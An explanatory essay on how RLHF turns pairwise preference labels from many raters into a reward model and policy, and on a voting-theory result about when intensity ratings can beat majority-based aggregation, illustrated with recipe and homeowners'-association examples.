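# Do pairwise labels lose welfare compared with intensity ratings when many anonymous raters disagree?

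## How pairwise labels from many people become one reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people like. Raters, meaning anyone whose judgements of model responses are used in training, compare pairs of responses. In the standard form of the method, each comparison produces a pairwise label, which records which response the rater preferred but not how strongly. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to give any response a score, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

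Pairwise labels don't record how strongly raters prefer one response to another. This matters little when raters agree. When they disagree, most may slightly prefer a response that a few find much worse, and the labels would be the same if those few had barely minded. In voting theory, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) proved in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* that, under certain conditions, two voters lose nothing by ignoring strength of preference, but three or more sometimes do.

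### From two responses to a trained policy

Suppose a user asks a model for a quick noodle recipe. The developers sample two responses from the model, A with a peanut sauce and B with soy and ginger. Three raters read both, and two choose A and one chooses B. The dataset now holds three entries for this comparison, each containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

To get from triples to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

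P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra output layer that returns a single number.

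Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, derives the loss from there in a few lines: write down the probability of each label, take the logarithm, and flip the sign so that smaller is better. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the result is

Loss = sum over all triples of log( 1 + e^( −( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ) )

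For the noodle recipes, call the gap between A and B d. The two labels for A contribute 2·log(1 + e^(−d)) and the label for B contributes log(1 + e^d). At d = 0 the total is 2.08. Raising d makes the first part smaller and the second part larger, and the total bottoms out at 1.91, where σ(d) equals two thirds. That happens at d = log 2, or about 0.69. A two-to-one split among the raters has become a score gap of 0.69. (A real reward model cannot set each gap freely, because the same network has to score every other response too, but this is the value towards which these three labels pull it.)

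The loss doesn't depend on who gave each label, so swapping the first and third raters would leave the sum unchanged. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey this aggregation step in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They explain that it assumes raters are interchangeable and that conflicting labels are noisy readings of one shared truth. On that view, the 0.69 measures how reliably raters recognise A as the better answer. If the raters want different things, the same 0.69 just restates the vote count. With many candidate responses and ideal data, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda score, the probability that a rater prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Some developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the model, which discards even the two-to-one split.

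The last step trains the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy. The objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(new policy, old policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that departure. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new policy gives each response its old probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the old model wrote A and B equally often and λ = 0.1. The reward gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) then makes the odds of A over B e^(ln 2/0.1) = 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. A two-to-one split among raters has produced a model that almost never writes the soy-and-ginger recipe. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that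 aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can grow large in the policy.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose two of the raters prefer A because they find the peanut sauce a little tastier, and the third prefers B because of a peanut allergy. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. A's utility is 1 higher than B's for each of the first two raters and 5 lower for the third.

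The size of such a difference is a person's intensity. A pairwise label records only the direction of the difference, so it is ordinal information. A rating is cardinal information because it is a number meant to express how strongly a rater prefers or values a response. Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility, which assumes that a unit of utility is the same size for everyone. Serving A instead of B changes welfare by 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so by that measure the three labels produced the wrong policy.

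If the allergic rater were replaced by someone who mildly dislikes peanuts, with a difference of 0.5, serving A would raise welfare by 1.5, and a policy that favours A would be right. But the labels would be the same in both cases, so the loss, the reward and the policy would be too. No method of fitting these three labels could distinguish the cases, because the labels don't record how strong each preference is.

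### What developers collect in 2025 and 2026

Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales for rating one response as slightly or much better than the other, with five steps in some projects and eight in Anthropic's early work. Public sites such as Arena let visitors compare two anonymous models and choose one or call a tie, and many products ask only for a thumb up or down. The reward model usually receives less information than the rater entered. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that almost everyone in practice reduces the comparisons to chosen and rejected and keeps the ratings separately.

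Meta tried to preserve the strength of raters' preferences when training Llama 2. It added a margin to the loss, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore its rival by more. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

NVIDIA has given the best public account of how a developer combines labels from several raters per pair. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released about 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Raters could also mark both responses as invalid, and the team removed any pair that even one rater marked this way. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three closest ratings. If those differed by more than two points,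 it removed the pair; otherwise it averaged them and rounded the result. The team did not train the reward model on pairs with a final score of zero.

In the noodle example, that procedure records the two mild preferences for A as −1 and −1, and the allergic rater's grade as +3. Because the grades differ by four points, it discards the pair. If two more raters mildly like peanuts, it keeps the pair but discards the +3 as an outlier and records −1. Wang and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that large disagreement suggests an overly subjective task or a rater who missed something important. That is sensible when there is a right answer, but when the raters' interests differ, the procedure deletes intensity information in just the cases where it could have changed the outcome.

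Much of the judging has meanwhile passed to AI. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, puts the price of one human preference at $1 to $10 or more, against less than a cent for an AI judgement, and describes AI feedback as having become the default. For mathematics and code, developers can often skip preferences altogether and check the answer by rule or by running tests. Preferences remain for the tasks that nobody can check this way, and recent open recipes handle those quite differently:

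- *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a generative reward model: a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before it grades them. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a comparative grade from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it to match the grades in HelpSteer3, a set of Arena votes and synthetic safety data. In RLHF the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, the reward model compares each with its two neighbours in a ring, and the average of the two scores becomes the basis of the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) draws on the same human data but compares every pair.
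- The team behind *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new human labels for this stage. It took an open reward model off the shelf, and with it whatever mixture of judgements had gone into that model.
- For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the conventional scalar reward model. The policy itself acts as judge, guided by written rubrics, and learns to judge and to answer together. DeepSeek reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

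The leading closed laboratories disclose less. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that crowd workers help improve its models through tasks including "preference selection". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, data made by vendors and interactions with products such as ChatGPT, but does not explain how the company gathers preferences. According to Lambert's lecture on synthetic data, frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though outsiders do not know the exact balance between human and AI labels.

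In 2026, human comparisons therefore still train some reward models directly, but they also influence training indirectly through AI judges. An AI judge learns from a fairly small set of human comparisons, then grades far more responses than people ever saw. If that set has lost the allergic rater's +3, the judge has no human example from which to learn it.

### The voting result

One remedy is to ask each rater for a number and serve the response with the larger total, but this gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In the noodle case, the honest reports are +1, +1 and −5, so the total is −3 and B wins. If the first rater writes +5 instead of +1, the total becomes +1 and A wins, which is what that rater wanted. The allergic rater might foresee this and write −50. Adding up the numbers is therefore not incentive compatible, which would require that reporting truthfully be each person's best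 choice when the others do so. It also fails the Bayesian version of this test, in which "best" means best on average over what the others are likely to report.

The theorem also requires anonymity, meaning that the outcome stays the same when the same reports come from different people. Adding up the numbers and the Bradley–Terry loss both meet this requirement, but a rule that counted the allergic rater's label five times would not.

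Azrieli and colleagues consider n voters who either adopt a proposal or keep the status quo. In the recipe case, the proposal would be to serve A instead of B. Each voter has a nonzero value for the proposal, which may be positive or negative. These values are independent random draws from distributions that may differ between voters but have the same set of possible values. Everyone knows the distributions, but only the voter knows the value drawn. A voting rule turns the reported values into a probability of adoption. An ordinal rule depends only on which voters are in favour, and an anonymous ordinal rule depends only on how many are. The natural candidates are the qualified majority rules, which adopt the proposal if at least k of the n voters favour it, for a fixed k.

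The theorem for two voters is that, whatever the two distributions are, one of the two qualified majority rules (adopt if anyone is in favour, or adopt only if both are) gives the highest expected welfare of any anonymous and Bayesian incentive-compatible rule.

The theorem depends heavily on the last condition. If two voters have values +1 and −5 and one vote in favour is enough, the proposal passes and welfare falls by 4. Someone who knew both values would have blocked it. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares majority rules only with other rules that treat the voters alike and give them no reason to misreport, and only on average over all the values the voters might have had.

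For every number of voters n ≥ 3, there are distributions of voters' values under which some anonymous, incentive-compatible rule that uses intensity yields higher expected welfare than every anonymous ordinal rule. But if all voters draw their values from the same distribution, a qualified majority rule is still optimal, however many voters there are. The advantage of intensity also disappears if the rule need not be anonymous. Azrieli and Kim showed in 2014 that ordinal rules are then always optimal, since the rule can give some people's votes more weight.

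The paper's opening example is a homeowners' association that votes on projects such as renovating the pool. One member usually cares far more about such projects than another, and even an outsider could tell this without knowing their views on this particular pool. That member has high stakes, meaning a high average intensity over many decisions. Counting votes anonymously cannot give this member's vote more weight, but a rule that uses reported intensity sometimes can.

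## Why majority rule is optimal for two anonymous voters

With two voters, a rule that asks for intensity ratings cannot do better than majority rule if it is anonymous and gives neither voter a reason to misreport. This holds even if one member of a two-person homeowners' association cares ten times as much about the pool as the other. Preventing misreporting leaves little room for intensity to affect the outcome, and with two voters anonymity removes that room.

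### The model

In the model of Azrieli and colleagues, let vᵢ be voter i's value for the proposal, with the status quo worth zero, and let f(v₁, v₂) be the probability that the rule adopts the proposal. Anonymity means, for example, that f(2, −1) = f(−1, 2). Every voter has some chance of favoring the proposal and some chance of opposing it. All voters also share one set of possible values, so a member who rarely cares about the pool must have some chance, however small, of caring as much as anyone.

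The model does not allow payments. With payments, a rule could make exaggeration expensive by charging people for swaying the decision. Schmitz and Tröger (2006), in *Garbled Elections*, point out that such schemes fail when some people cannot afford the charge, and that the standard version typically runs a surplus or a deficit.

The model covers only rules under which voters report their values directly. This restriction doesn't exclude any outcome that a more elaborate procedure could achieve, a result economists call the revelation principle. Suppose the voters in such a procedure settle on strategies from which none of them wants to depart. A direct rule could take their reported values and apply those strategies for them. The outcomes would be the same, and each voter would do best to report truthfully.

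### Why only the sign of a report counts on average

Suppose two voters each have a value of −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a rule adopts the proposal if their reports add up to more than zero and tosses a coin if they add up to zero. If the other voter reports truthfully, the proposal passes with probability 7/8 when a voter reports 2 and 5/8 when they report 1. A voter whose true value is 1 also wants the proposal to pass, so they will report 2.

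The same reasoning works for any rule. A voter with value v who reports r has expected utility v · P(r), where P(r) is the probability of adoption after that report, averaged over what the others may report. Because the values are independent, knowing v does not help predict the other reports, so P does not depend on v. (This step would fail if the values were correlated.) Every voter with a positive value therefore sends the report with the highest P, whether the value is 1 or 1,000.

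Truthful reporting therefore requires that all of voter i's positive reports lead to a single average probability of adoption, cᵢ⁺, and all negative reports to a single average probability, cᵢ⁻, with cᵢ⁺ at least as large as cᵢ⁻. Conversely, any rule with this property is Bayesian incentive compatible. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, prove this equivalence for identical voters, and it also holds for voters who differ. We call it the sign lemma.

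The lemma restricts only averages, so the size of a voter's report can still affect the outcome in individual cases. Schmitz and Tröger illustrate this with the same two voters and a different rule: adopt if both are in favour, toss a coin if the reports add up to zero, and reject otherwise. A voter who reports 2 gets a coin toss against a −2 and a rejection against a −1, while a voter who reports 1 gets a rejection against a −2 and a coin toss against a −1. Both can expect adoption with probability 5/8, and a voter who reports −1 or −2 can expect it with probability 1/8, so the size of a report changes which disagreements are settled by a coin toss but not how often the voter wins.

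A stricter standard requires truthful reporting to be best for each voter whatever the others report, not just on average. Schmitz and Tröger show that an anonymous rule meeting this standard can depend only on the number of voters in favour, so intensity has no role even in individual cases.

The sign lemma also gives a short formula for welfare. Let pᵢ be the probability that voter i favours the proposal, Uᵢ⁺ the voter's average intensity when in favour, and Uᵢ⁻ the average intensity when opposed. The expected welfare of any Bayesian incentive-compatible rule is

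W = sum over all voters of [ pᵢ · Uᵢ⁺ · cᵢ⁺ − (1 − pᵢ) · Uᵢ⁻ · cᵢ⁻ ]

The formula comes from multiplying each of a voter's possible values by the probability of adoption at that value, then averaging. This probability is cᵢ⁺ for all positive values and cᵢ⁻ for all negative values, so each constant factors out of its part of the average. Welfare depends on the rule only through these two numbers per voter, so two rules with the same numbers yield the same welfare even if they decide individual cases differently.

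In the coin-toss example, each voter is in favour half the time and has an average intensity of 1.5 on either side. Welfare under the coin-toss rule, which uses intensity, is 2 × (0.75 × 5/8 − 0.75 × 1/8) = 0.75. A rule that ignores intensity and adopts only if both voters are in favour has c⁺ = 1/2 and c⁻ = 0, which gives the same welfare.

### Identical voters

Suppose that all n voters draw their values from the same distribution, and take any anonymous, incentive-compatible rule. We can replace it with a rule that depends only on who is in favour. For each possible set of supporters, the new rule's adoption probability is the original rule's average over all the values those supporters and their opponents might have. This leaves every c⁺ and c⁻ unchanged, so voters still have no reason to misreport, and welfare stays the same. Because the voters are identical, two sets of supporters of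 the same size produce the same average, so the new rule is also anonymous and needs only a count of votes. Schmitz and Tröger give this argument in an appendix to their 2006 paper.

It remains to choose the best decision for each count. If k voters are in favour, adoption changes welfare on average by k·U⁺ − (n − k)·U⁻, which is positive when

k > n · U⁻ / (U⁺ + U⁻)

The best rule is the qualified majority rule whose k is the smallest whole number above this threshold.

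Suppose that supporters gain 1 on average and opponents lose 3. The threshold is then 3/4 of the voters. A group of five needs four votes, because four supporters gain 4 in total and one opponent loses 3, whereas three supporters would gain 3 and two opponents would lose 6. In a group of 100, the gains of 75 supporters exactly match the losses of 25 opponents, so adoption raises total welfare only with at least 76 votes. If instead supporters gain 3 and opponents lose 1, the proposal should be adopted whenever more than a quarter of the voters support it, even if they are a minority.

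Voters don't report intensities under this rule, but to set k the designer has to know one fact about intensities, the ratio of U⁻ to U⁺, which Schmitz and Tröger call the bias, b. The required share of votes is b/(1 + b). The designer doesn't need to know how many people will vote or how likely they are to be in favour.

We cannot estimate this ratio from pairwise labels alone. The Bradley–Terry fit to the noodle labels gives both responses equal scores when the raters split evenly, but an even split is the right break-even point only if both sides care equally on average. Assuming they do may be reasonable for two responses sampled from the same model, since nobody can tell in advance which one will draw stronger objections, but it is a bad guess when one response belongs to a recognisable kind, such as recipes with a common allergen.

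Schmitz and Tröger's 2010 paper covers the balanced case, in which each option is equally likely to attract any given strength of preference. Simple majority is then the best anonymous, incentive-compatible rule. Even voters who already know their own values would agree to choose it over any other incentive-compatible rule that treats voters alike and options alike. This includes voters with very high values, because under truthful reporting a strong supporter has the same chance of winning as a weak one, and simple majority makes that chance as high as possible.

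Rae (1969) began this line of work in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* by comparing all the rules that require k votes out of n by how often a typical committee member gets their way. He set intensity aside as theoretically intractable and treated every issue as equally important to everyone. In a committee of five whose members are each as likely to vote yes as no, a member gets their way 11/16 of the time under majority rule, compared with 17/32 under unanimity. Michael Taylor proved the general result the same year. According to Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, later work extended it to votes of unequal weight, showing that a rule maximises a weighted sum of the voters' chances of getting their way if and only if it is a weighted majority rule.

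Schmitz and Tröger also arrived at Rae's criterion, but they started by allowing voters to report intensities. They found that in the balanced case, once voters report truthfully, the only thing left to maximise is the chance of getting one's way. The assumption Rae made for lack of a better one therefore follows from incentives. Rae also recognised that some people have "positional preferences", meaning that they mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. In the threshold formula, these preferences correspond to a U⁻ larger than U⁺.

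The best rule that people have no reason to game can still fall far short of the best imaginable rule. Schmitz and Tröger (2006) measure the gap by comparing majority rule's improvement over a coin toss with the improvement that someone who knew every value could achieve. With 100 voters who are equally likely to be on either side, and the same average intensity on both, the best majority rule secures at least about 71% of that improvement if no value exceeds twice the average intensity. If values can reach ten times the average, it secures at least about 32%. The worst case is a population in which a few people care enormously and the rest hardly at all, because those who hardly care can outvote those who do. When the average voter clearly leans one way and intensities have an upper limit, the loss vanishes as the group grows.

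The model also treats each decision separately, but raters usually judge many pairs. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that linking many independent, identical decisions can bring welfare arbitrarily close to the full-information level without payments.

### Two voters who differ

The averaging argument fails when the voters draw their values from different distributions. Azrieli and colleagues show why with an example:

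| Value | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for voter 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Probability for voter 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Their rule for these two voters adopts the proposal unless exactly one of them reports −2. This is odd, since the proposal passes even if both report −2. But the rule is anonymous, and neither voter can gain by lying, because the other reports −2 half the time and so the chance of adoption is 1/2 whatever the first reports.

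We average over intensities as before. If only voter 1 is in favour, the proposal passes when voter 2's value is −1 rather than −2, which has probability 1/3. If only voter 2 is in favour, it passes with probability 1/4. A lone yes from voter 1 therefore counts for more than a lone yes from voter 2, so the averaged rule is not anonymous. An anonymous rule that uses intensity can, in effect, give people different weights without using their identities. The theorem for two voters shows that this never raises welfare above that of the better of the two qualified majority rules.

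The proof starts by limiting each voter's influence. We replace voter 2 with a copy of voter 1, whose value is drawn independently from voter 1's distribution, and keep the rule unchanged. The averages c₂⁺ and c₂⁻ still apply to the copy because they depend on the other voter, who is still voter 1. This step assumes that both voters have the same set of possible values. The probability that the copy is in favour and the proposal passes is p₁·c₂⁺. The probability that the copy is opposed and the proposal passes is (1 − p₁)·c₂⁻. We call the difference between these two probabilities D.

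Under anonymity, swapping the two reports changes nothing, so the same calculation for voter 1 also gives D. Now add the two together, counting +1 for each supporter and −1 for each opponent whenever the proposal passes. If one is in favour and the other opposed, the contributions cancel. What remains is

D = P(both in favour, and it passes) − P(both opposed, and it passes)

The first probability cannot exceed p₁², the chance that two draws from voter 1's distribution are both positive. The second cannot be negative. So

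p₁·c₂⁺ − (1 − p₁)·c₂⁻ ≤ p₁²

and, with the roles exchanged,

p₂·c₁⁺ − (1 − p₂)·c₁⁻ ≤ p₂²

The cases in which the two voters disagree cancel out, so any way of deciding those cases by intensity drops out too. This happens because two voters can disagree only one against one. Three voters can also split two against one, and those splits do not cancel.

In the pool example, suppose each member is in favour half the time, member 1's value is nearly always +10 or −10, and member 2's is nearly always +1 or −1. With p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, both inequalities reduce to c⁺ − c⁻ ≤ 1/2, so a member who switches from no to yes can raise the chance of adoption by at most 50 percentage points. Expected welfare is about 5·(c₁⁺ − c₁⁻) + 0.5·(c₂⁺ − c₂⁻), so it can be at most about 2.75, which both qualified majority rules reach.

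Letting member 1 decide alone would yield about 5, but that rule is not anonymous. Azrieli and Kim found in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (2014) that the best rule without anonymity is a weighted majority rule in which each voter's weight reflects how much they stand to gain from getting their way. Here, member 1 would get about ten times the weight of member 2. Requiring anonymity therefore deprives the association of nearly half the welfare it could have had, and asking the members for numerical ratings recovers none of it.

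When the probabilities of support are not 1/2, the two inequalities restrict combinations of c⁺ and c⁻, so the proof has to find the best combination. There are four unknowns: c₁⁺, c₁⁻, c₂⁺ and c₂⁻. They must also satisfy an equation, because the overall probability of adoption has to come out the same from either voter's side:

p₁·c₁⁺ + (1 − p₁)·c₁⁻ = p₂·c₂⁺ + (1 − p₂)·c₂⁻

At the optimum both inequalities hold with equality. If either had slack, one could raise a c⁺ or lower a c⁻ without violating the other conditions, and welfare would go up. That makes three equations for four unknowns, and since all four are probabilities, the solutions form a line segment. Its two ends are:

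| Rule | c₁⁺ | c₁⁻ | c₂⁺ | c₂⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if either voter is in favour | 1 | p₂ | 1 | p₁ |
| Adopt only if both are in favour | p₂ | 0 | p₁ | 0 |

These are the two qualified majority rules, and the points between them correspond to choosing between the two by lottery. Welfare is linear in the four numbers, so no point on the segment gives higher welfare than the better endpoint. Every anonymous, incentive-compatible rule satisfies the inequalities and the equation, so none of them does better either.

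Lang and Mishra (2022) give a related result in *Symmetric reduced form voting*. For symmetric voting rules, every attainable set of such average probabilities can be produced by a lottery over qualified majority rules and "qualified anti-majority" rules.

The two candidate rules differ only when exactly one voter is in favour, so the choice between them depends on the sign of

p₁(1 − p₂)·(U₁⁺ − U₂⁻) + p₂(1 − p₁)·(U₂⁺ − U₁⁻)

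If this is positive, one vote should be enough, and if it is negative, both should be required. As with identical voters, the designer cannot determine the sign from the votes and needs to know the average intensities.

In the example with the odd rule, voter 1 is in favour with probability 1/3 and voter 2 with probability 1/4. A supporter gains 1.5 on average. Voter 1 loses 1.75 on average when opposed and voter 2 about 1.67, so a lone supporter's gain never makes up for the other's expected loss, and unanimity is the better rule. The welfare figures bear this out:

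| Rule | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Adopt unless exactly one voter reports −2 | −37/48 ≈ −0.77 |
| Never adopt | 0 |
| Adopt if either voter is in favour | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Adopt only if both are in favour | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Adopt whenever the true values add up to more than zero | 5/16 ≈ 0.31 |

The rule that uses intensity does worse than never adopting anything. The welfare in the last row can't be achieved, because voters would exaggerate. It is about 0.06 higher than under unanimity, entirely because of cases where one voter's value is 2 and the other's is −1. Adopting the proposal would then add 1 to welfare, but unanimity blocks it. Dropping anonymity would not help here, since Azrieli and Kim's weighted majority rule also requires both voters to be in favor, so the whole loss in this example comes from the need to keep reports truthful.

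## How a third voter can make intensity useful

When three voters split two to one, it matters who is in the minority. Suppose two members of a homeowners' association live beside the pool and a third lives at the far end of the street. A pool renovation is worth 10 to each of the pool's neighbours if they like the plan and −100 if they dislike it. To the distant member, it is worth 1 or −1. Each member is equally likely to favour or oppose the plan, independently of the others. The numbers come from Azrieli and colleagues. If two members vote in favour, adopting the plan changes welfare by 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 when the distant member is opposed, but by 10 − 100 + 1 = −89 when one of the neighbours is. The vote count is the same in both cases, but someone who saw the members' values could tell them apart, even without names.

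### The best rule that only counts votes

There are six kinds of outcome:

| Neighbours | Distant member | Probability | Change in welfare if the plan passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for | For | 1/8 | 21 |
| Both for | Against | 1/8 | 19 |
| Split | For | 1/4 | −89 |
| Split | Against | 1/4 | −91 |
| Both against | For | 1/8 | −199 |
| Both against | Against | 1/8 | −201 |

Under simple majority, the association adopts the plan in the first three rows, so expected welfare is 21/8 + 19/8 − 89/4 = −17.25, which is worse than never renovating. When exactly two members are in favour, the objector has a two-in-three chance of being a neighbour with 100 to lose, and adoption changes welfare by −53 on average. The best anonymous ordinal rule is therefore unanimity, under which the plan passes only in the first row and expected welfare is 21/8 = 2.625. Someone who knew every value would also adopt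 the plan in the second row, raising expected welfare to 5.

### A rule that uses the reported values

Azrieli and colleagues propose a rule under which each member reports one of the four values −100, −1, 1 and 10. The plan passes if the reports, in any order, are

- all positive,
- 10, 10 and −1,
- 1, 1 and −100, or
- −100, −100 and −100.

Otherwise the status quo stays. If everyone is truthful, the last two cases never arise, because only the neighbours have values of 10 or −100 and only the distant member has 1 or −1. The rule therefore never has to pass a plan that all three members claim to hate, which would look absurd. In practice, it adopts the plan whenever both neighbours want it. Its expected welfare is 5, as high as if someone who knew every value made the decision.

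To check that nobody gains by misreporting, we look at each possible report and ask when the plan passes, given that the other two are truthful:

| Report | If a neighbour makes it, the plan passes when | Chance | If the distant member makes it, the plan passes when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | the other neighbour is for | 1/2 | both neighbours are for | 1/4 |
| 1 | the distant member is for | 1/2 | both neighbours are for | 1/4 |
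| −1 | never | 0 | both neighbours are for | 1/4 |
| −100 | never | 0 | both neighbours are against | 1/4 |

A neighbour who wants the plan has the same chance of it passing after either positive report, and a neighbour who opposes it can rule it out with either negative report. For the distant member, the chance of the plan passing is 1/4 whatever they report. The rule therefore satisfies the sign lemma and is incentive compatible.

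The odd outcomes are what make the chances equal. Without the one at three reports of −100, a distant member who opposed the plan could write −100 instead of −1 and always block it. With it, that exaggeration still blocks the plan when both neighbours want it, but forces it through when both hate it. The odd outcome at 1, 1 and −100 plays a similar part for the neighbours. Without it, a neighbour who reported 1 would have a chance of only 1/4, so a neighbour whose value really was 1 would write 10. (If raters report truthfully without being given a reason to, a developer can simply add up their ratings and needs none of this.)

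The neighbours get all the extra welfare. Each neighbour's expected welfare rises from 1.25 under unanimity to 2.5 under the new rule, while the distant member's falls from 0.125 to zero. The rule is formally anonymous, but a report of 10 or −100 probably comes from a neighbour, which lets the rule give the neighbours all the influence. An association that wants anonymity so that every member has an equal say might reasonably object.

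### Votes with names reach the same welfare

The association could also drop anonymity and keep the simple yes-or-no ballot. Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, derives the best such rule. Let aᵢ be voter i's average gain when in favour and bᵢ the average loss when opposed. The plan should pass if the supporters' gains add up to more than the opponents' losses. Adding the supporters' own bᵢ to both sides turns this into a weighted vote:

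adopt if the sum of (aᵢ + bᵢ) over supporters exceeds the sum of bᵢ over all voters

Each neighbour has a weight of 10 + 100 = 110, and the distant member has a weight of 2. The threshold is 100 + 100 + 1 = 201. The two neighbours reach 220, while one neighbour and the distant member reach 112, so the plan passes exactly when both neighbours want it. Welfare is 5 again.

| | Yes-or-no votes | Reported values |
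|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous** | 2.625 | 5 |
| **Names allowed** | 5 | 5 |

The loss in this example therefore occurs only when the association has neither the voters' names nor their reported values. With either, it would know which two-to-one splits to accept.

The weighted rule is the more robust of the two remedies. Each member does best by voting truthfully whatever the others do, and the rule works even if members know nothing about each other. Azrieli and Kim also showed that an incentive-compatible rule is a weighted majority rule exactly when no other incentive-compatible rule would make some voters better off without making others worse off, judged when each voter knows only their own value. But the association has to know who cast each vote and how much each member usually cares.

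### When unusual values do occur

The model requires all voters to share one set of possible values, but so far the neighbours and the distant member have none in common. Azrieli and colleagues therefore let each neighbour have a value of 1 with a small probability ε and −1 with the same probability, and let the distant member have 10 or −100 with probability ε each. The rule then narrowly fails the test. With ε = 0.001, the plan has a 0.05% chance of adoption if a neighbour who opposes it reports −1 and a 0.1% chance if they report −100, so they would understate their opposition.

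Azrieli and colleagues prove that a small correction can always repair this, though they find it hard to write one down. Anonymity and truthfulness require certain adoption probabilities, or averages of them, to be equal, which gives a system of linear equations. The number of independent equations is the same at ε = 0 as at any small positive ε, so the solutions shift gradually as ε grows, and there is always one close to the original rule. Its probabilities might fall slightly below 0 or above 1, but mixing in a little of another rule (half unanimity, half coin toss) corrects that. Welfare also changes gradually, so the corrected rule's welfare stays near 5 while unanimity's stays near 2.625.

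For three voters there is in fact a simple repair, which is to adopt the plan also when all three report −1. A neighbour's report of −1 then succeeds if the others both report 10 or both report −1, and a report of −100 succeeds if they both report 1 or both report −100. Each of these four pairs has probability ε(0.5 − ε), so the two negative reports are equally good for every ε. The same kind of check works for the other reports and for the distant member. Here is what the repaired rule achieves:

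| ε | Unanimity | Repaired rule with reported values | Weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 2.62 | 4.86 | 4.97 |
| 0.01 | 2.60 | 3.65 | 4.69 |
| 0.02 | 2.58 | 2.40 | 4.37 |

The odd outcomes now matter, because adopting a plan that leaves each of three members 100 worse off does great harm even if it happens rarely. At ε = 0.02, this harm outweighs the benefit. Other anonymous rules may do better at that value of ε. But the example clearly depends on a reported value being a very reliable sign of who sent it.

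### More voters

For any number of voters n, Azrieli and colleagues keep two high-stakes voters, whose values are M or −M², and give the other n − 2 voters values of 1 or −1. They choose M large enough that unanimity is the best rule based on counts alone and that two gains of M outweigh n − 2 losses of 1. Their rule adds three cases to unanimity. The proposal also passes if

- two voters report M and everyone else reports −1,
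- one voter reports −M² and everyone else reports 1, or
- three voters report −M² and everyone else reports 1.

Only the first of these occurs when everyone is truthful, and the other two again keep the voters from misreporting. In the limit of small ε, the ratio of this rule's welfare to that of unanimity is

4M / (2M + n − 2)

With three voters and M = 10, the ratio is 40/21, or about 1.9, and with M = 100 it is 1.99. Azrieli and colleagues found no three-voter example in which the ratio exceeds two, but they report that it can be higher with more voters.

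With more voters, though, reported values may not recover all the welfare lost to anonymity. For four voters and M = 10, unanimity yields 1.375, the rule above 2.5, and a weighted majority rule 5. No anonymous, incentive-compatible rule can reach 5. Such a rule would have to pass the proposal exactly when both high-stakes voters want it, so the proposal's chance of passing would have to be 1/2 after a high-stakes voter's positive report and 0 after a negative one. Suppose a high-stakes voter reports 1 and the two low-stakes voters disagree. The reports are then the same set of numbers as if the high-stakes voter had reported −1 and both low-stakes voters had been in favour, a case in which the proposal must fail. By the same argument, it must fail if both low-stakes voters are opposed. A report of 1 can therefore succeed only when both low-stakes voters are in favour, so its chance is at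 most 1/4 rather than the required 1/2. Nobody has worked out in general how much of the welfare lost to anonymity comes from ignoring intensity, and Azrieli and colleagues call this an open question.

### What the voters have to know

As Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge, truthful reporting under the cardinal rule depends on everyone knowing the distributions of values, and even a small error can undermine it. Suppose the association designed its rule for neighbours who favour a plan 50% of the time, but the distant member knows that the true figure is 51%. If that member opposes the plan, it passes with probability 0.51² ≈ 0.26 if they report −1 and 0.49² ≈ 0.24 if they report −100, so they will report −100. If the neighbours keep reporting truthfully, the plan now passes whenever both of them hate it and the distant member also opposes it, and expected welfare drops from about 5 to −21.4.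 The weighted majority rule would still give slightly more than 5.

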